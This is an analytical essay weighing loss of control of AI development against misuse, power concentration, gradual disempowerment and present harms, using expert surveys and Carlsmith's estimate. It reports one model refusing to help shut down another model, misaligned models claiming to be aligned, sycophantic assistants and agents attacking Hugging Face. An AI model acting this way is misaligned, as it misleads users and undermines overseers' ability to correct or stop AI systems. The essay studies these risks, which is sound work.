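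Suppose a clinic earns $300 from an hour of a doctor's work. If AI reads scans that no doctor could interpret, and the doctor uses the results to treat twice as many patients, the hour is worth up to $600 to the clinic. If AI can instead do the doctor's work for $20, the clinic has little reason to pay a doctor much more than that, so the doctor loses bargaining power. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too, and then can't easily change the arrangement.

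For the trap to occur, AI must resemble people in its abilities, but it need not share their motives or inner workings. Power looms, for example, replaced weavers without thinking like them. AI's uneven abilities therefore offer some protection, as long as people remain better at part of the work.

AI researchers could lose influence in the same way. Companies currently need their staff, which gives some weight to the employees who called for a slower pace. If AI did nearly all the research, a company could ignore such calls more easily. People would then have lost one of the checks on AI development, even though no AI system had disobeyed anyone.

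### Trusting systems that seem to be persons

People readily credit very simple systems with intelligence, and Bostrom uses the program ELIZA as an example. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, and it mostly turned users' statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

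Modern assistants give people far better reasons to trust them than earlier systems did, but training can also make them seem more trustworthy than they are. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites research showing that leading assistants often agree with what users already believe, partly because human raters prefer answers that match their own views. Someone who mistakes this for a friend's honest agreement may act on bad advice, even though the system had no intent to mislead them.

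Human likeness can also weaken oversight. When a colleague says they mean well, we usually count it as some evidence, and we may do the same with a humanlike AI. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some models with emergent misalignment gave harmful answers but still described themselves as aligned. Asking such a model about its values would falsely reassure people.

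Even open disagreement can put pressure on the people in charge. In the tests that Kahn describes, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused to help shut down the other model rather than scheming to save it. It called the shutdown unethical and said that its colleague deserved an appeals process. A manager might give in because the plea sounds like one from a conscientious employee, without knowing whether the model has anything like a conscience.

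## Whether loss of control is the main danger

If AI does nearly all the research at a company, people can lose influence over AI development even if every AI system follows its instructions. Several other dangers also don't require AI to disobey. Whether loss of control is the main danger depends on how it compares with these, and on what "main" means.

### Four meanings of "main"

The "main danger" could mean the most likely one, the most severe, the hardest to reverse, or the one that most needs work now. Fraud with faked voices already happens, but its victims can often recover. A permanent dictatorship is far less likely, but it might leave nobody able to undo it. Another researcher may be more useful on a smaller danger that hardly anyone studies than on a larger one that thousands of people already study.

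We can combine likelihood and severity by multiplying them, but the result may depend on a probability nobody knows. If one danger has an even chance of killing a million people, and another has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion, the expected deaths are 500,000 and 80 million, so the second danger looks 160 times as bad. But if the second danger's real probability is 0.005 per cent, its expected deaths fall to 400,000, which makes it the smaller danger.

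Experts' rankings also change with the question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over five years. The experts answered in three rounds, saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their average estimates for five of the risks were:

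| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts did not rank environmental harm among the five most severe risks if no new measures were taken, but with pragmatic measures they gave it a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe, tied for the highest. When they instead named the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first and concentration of power second. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

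Loss of control of AI development was not one of the study's 24 risks. Parts of it fall under dangerous capabilities, which include skill at AI development, and other parts fall under misalignment and competition, so the study can't show where it would rank. The study is also a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because it puts a $100 billion loss and human extinction in the same category.

### Deliberate misuse

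The argument that misuse is the main danger doesn't depend on any theory about AI systems' goals. Some people already want to commit mass murder, but few of them have the skills. If 1,000 people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 1 per cent a year. If AI gave the same knowledge to 100,000 people, each equally unlikely to try, the chance would be 63 per cent.

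These numbers are invented, and an attacker needs more than knowledge. But the calculation shows why misuse can become likely even if AI makes nobody more violent. Loss of control requires a longer chain of events than misuse does.

Misuse is usually easier to recover from than loss of control, because most attacks leave governments, hospitals and security teams able to respond. An engineered pandemic could be an exception. One of the main defences against misuse also depends on developers keeping control of their models. They can refuse dangerous requests, restrict access to a model or withdraw it only if they control it and haven't published it.

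### Concentration of power

Better control of AI may worsen a different danger, the concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A ruler or company with an obedient AI workforce would need far fewer of them. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. An intelligence explosion could also turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first.

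LeCun considers the concentration of power more dangerous than an AI takeover. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get nearly all their information through AI. The AI's owner could then influence what a whole population believes without giving anyone an order.

This danger is about as hard to reverse as loss of control, because a regime that needs few people's cooperation is hard to overthrow. Solving alignment would not prevent it, and could make it more likely if "aligned" meant only that AI obeyed its owner. An AI that refused to help with a coup would be safer in this respect, but its developers would have to give it a reason to disobey some orders.

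Remedies for the two dangers can also conflict. Limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies makes the companies easier to inspect and the models harder to misuse, but it also concentrates power. Wide release has the opposite effects. Anyone who proposes strict control of AI therefore has to explain who will oversee those exercising it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose power without a coup or a runaway machine. Saeri and colleagues summarise a recent argument of this kind: economies, states and cultures still need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. These checks may weaken as AI takes over what people now provide.

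For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that rely on oil. The companies would gain influence over the government, which could then make it easier to replace more workers with AI. Each decision might be sensible for whoever made it.

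David Krueger co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and runs a nonprofit that works on risks to society from AI. He told the L.A. Times that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it" (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). His examples include decisions about whom to kill in a war.

This argument does not depend on AI systems being misaligned or progress being rapid, so an off switch and a slower pace would not be enough. The process it describes may also be hard to reverse, because there is no moment when everyone can see that something has gone wrong. But a slow process gives people time to respond while they can still vote, for example by taxing AI and sharing the income. People can also keep influence without doing paid work, as pensioners do. It is less clear whether their votes would count for as much if the state no longer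 depended on anyone's work.

AI companies could be among the first places where gradual disempowerment happens, as their staff hand over one research task after another to AI systems. It would then be one way of losing control of AI development rather than a separate danger.

### Harms that already happen

If dangers are ranked by likelihood, present harms clearly come first because they are already happening. AI helps people commit fraud, invades privacy and discriminates against some groups. People can count the victims, test remedies and take companies to court, which they can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't occurred.

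Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that the percentages people quote for human extinction have no data behind them and distract from what is really going on. She is right that a figure such as 10 per cent is a personal judgement that looks more scientific because it is a number. But nobody could collect data on how often humanity goes extinct, and the lack of data doesn't make the risk small.

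Concern about extinction may distract politicians from other harms of AI, such as fraud, though this effect is hard to measure. Their time is limited, so a hearing on extinction may displace one on fraud. However, some policies help with both problems, such as making companies report incidents and letting outsiders test their models.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument about losing control starts from a mistaken picture of AI. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they consider AI important and compare it to electricity, the car and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so.

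*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that use it, and the diffusion of both through society. Narayanan gives the example of language models, which were followed by code editors built on them, and then by people using those editors to make simple apps for themselves. Further changes come only when people adapt what they do to the new tools. A model's test scores are of little use in predicting how long these later stages will take, because a capable model may still be too unreliable for a useful product. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons to adopt new tools slowly.

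If powerful AI spreads slowly, people can notice problems and fix them, and keep control by ordinary means such as audits, restricted permissions and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore worry more about what people do with AI, from terrorism to business practices that increase inequality. They want to make society more resilient, partly by preventing the concentration of power. They fear that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting AI to a few companies, would make society less resilient if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

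The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario describes rapid progress towards superintelligence, disagrees with nearly all of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI well enough without aligning it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, criticises two predictions in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The post argues that events have already refuted some of their predictions on these subjects or soon will.

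Failed predictions about particular skills don't refute the argument about diffusion. A more serious weakness is that a company using its own model for research can skip most of the stages.

The two camps are closer on this than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025), they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. So the normal-technology view doesn't rule out loss of control of AI development as a danger, but it denies that this is the likely course of events.

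The events of 2026 support both sides. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic counts against the idea that AI research would change as slowly as the rest of the economy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did harm before they had become part of any product. But a defender of the normal-technology view can reply that better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI eventually contained its agents and then tightened its controls. This is roughly how people made earlier technologies safer.

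### Whether loss of control comes first

Loss of control of AI development could be the main danger even if it is not the most likely one, because it could make other dangers worse. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would leave less time to prepare for biological attacks, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. If people also lost control of development, they couldn't hold back a capability until defences were ready.

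How much losing control of AI development matters depends on how dangerous AI would be if people kept control. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster from misuse is 10 per cent if people keep control and 30 per cent if they lose it, and that the chance of losing it is 25 per cent. The overall chance of a misuse disaster is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 per cent. Guaranteeing control would lower this to 10 per cent, removing a third of the risk. That is a large benefit from solving one problem, but the remaining risk would need other remedies.

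The argument can also rank a different danger first. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study of 24 risks, told MIT Sloan that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If companies lose control because they are racing, by the same reasoning competition comes before loss of control. Concentration of power may come before both, if a government or chief executive with no checks on them can order reckless research.

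The first problem in a chain of causes isn't necessarily the best one to work on first. A government may find it easier to protect the public from pathogens than to slow an international race. The stronger reason for starting with control of AI development is that people may be unable to regain it once they have lost it, whereas they can strengthen other defences after a partial failure.

### Carlsmith's estimate

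An estimate that multiplies the chances of several steps, such as the six premises of the argument about losing control, is very sensitive to the chance given to each step. For example, five steps at 60 per cent each give about 8 per cent, while five at 90 per cent each give about 59 per cent. Two people who both find every step more likely than not can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of seven.

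The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He gave a probability for each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier premises were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
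| Aligning it is much harder than building misaligned AI that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith first published this estimate in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Modest increases in the first five probabilities, to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, would be enough to produce that change.

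A common objection is that the steps are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps are true, but people find it hard to fully imagine that they are. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance if it is hard and a 30 per cent chance if it is easy. Each step on its own then has a 60 per cent chance. But the chance of all five is the average of 59 per cent and 0.2 per cent, or about 30 per cent, which is nearly four times the 8 per cent we would get by treating the steps as independent. This is because the first step coming true is evidence that AI is hard to control, which raises the chance of the second to 75 per cent.

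A chain of premises also covers only one route to disaster. Even if there are no strong incentives to build AI that makes plans, people might still lose control in some other way. On the other hand, an author can make almost any conclusion look more likely by combining several doubtful steps into one. Writing the steps down at least lets readers see where they disagree.

Carlsmith's figure is an estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power, not for loss of control of AI development. He wrote that he focused less than some others on recursive self-improvement and very rapid progress. People could lose control of development even if AI systems don't seek power, because the systems could become too complicated and numerous to check. That would make loss of control of development more likely than the catastrophe he describes, but less certain to be catastrophic.

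### What researchers say

The newest large survey to ask for a probability is the fourth by AI Impacts, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

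Newspapers often describe the survey result as the chance that AI kills everyone, but the question also covers futures in which people survive but hold no power. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the answers were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher. The answers vary too much for the median to represent a consensus.

A University College London survey that asked researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" gave different results. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, while 11 per cent mentioned malicious use. Another 4 per cent were about alignment and control, 2 per cent about advanced AI, 1.6 per cent about speed and 1 per cent about disempowerment. Together with existential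 risk, these make up at most 12 per cent, well below the nearly 25 per cent that mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or careless use.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher may think there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still worry most about something more likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68 per cent of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists also gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

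In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 per cent chose malicious use and 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as concentration of power and economic disruption, both ahead of misalignment. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. These answers don't conflict with the first set, because self-improving AI could also be dangerous through misuse. The sample is small and may not represent the field.

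A smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), covered the automation of AI research in more depth, through interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called it one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Eighteen said it would amplify other risks, and one of them said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

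This interview study is the best direct support for the view that loss of control comes first, but its sample is skewed towards that view. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited through papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, through related workshops and through personal contacts. They also looked for dissenters, and 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

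The paper is also inconsistent about what worried interviewees most. Its abstract lists concentration of power and secret acceleration as the most frequent concerns, but its detailed results show concentration of power coming up in only six interviews. Douglas and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they were not neutral about these risks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, without naming a main danger. It treats loss of control as a malfunction. According to the report, current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good, though they were improving at relevant ones, such as working on their own, and experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. The report came out in February, before the attack on Hugging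 Face. That attack probably wouldn't have met the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

### Who answers and who warns

Survey results depend heavily on who answers, and people who attend an event on existential risk are more worried than most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience nearly the same question as AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among researchers in 2023.

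The AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less, and its answers are nearly two years old. Expert panels have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. Underestimating progress makes the experts' reassurance about timing less valuable, though it doesn't mean that they also underestimate danger.

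Staff at the companies know more and have more at stake. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Neither gave a calculation that others could check.

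A company can gain from such warnings because they make its product sound powerful and may lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Governments often lack the skills to check what companies tell them. In IST's survey *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, national security experts said that policymakers depend on industry for expertise and have trouble separating hype from technical reality.

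But a company that issues warnings can also lose money and staff and face regulation, and someone who resigns gives up a salary. Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun runs a company that is betting against language models, and some academics told Field and colleagues that other academics might treat them as cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion.

Palisade Research, the group behind the shutdown experiments, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are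 overrepresented. When asked whether such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.
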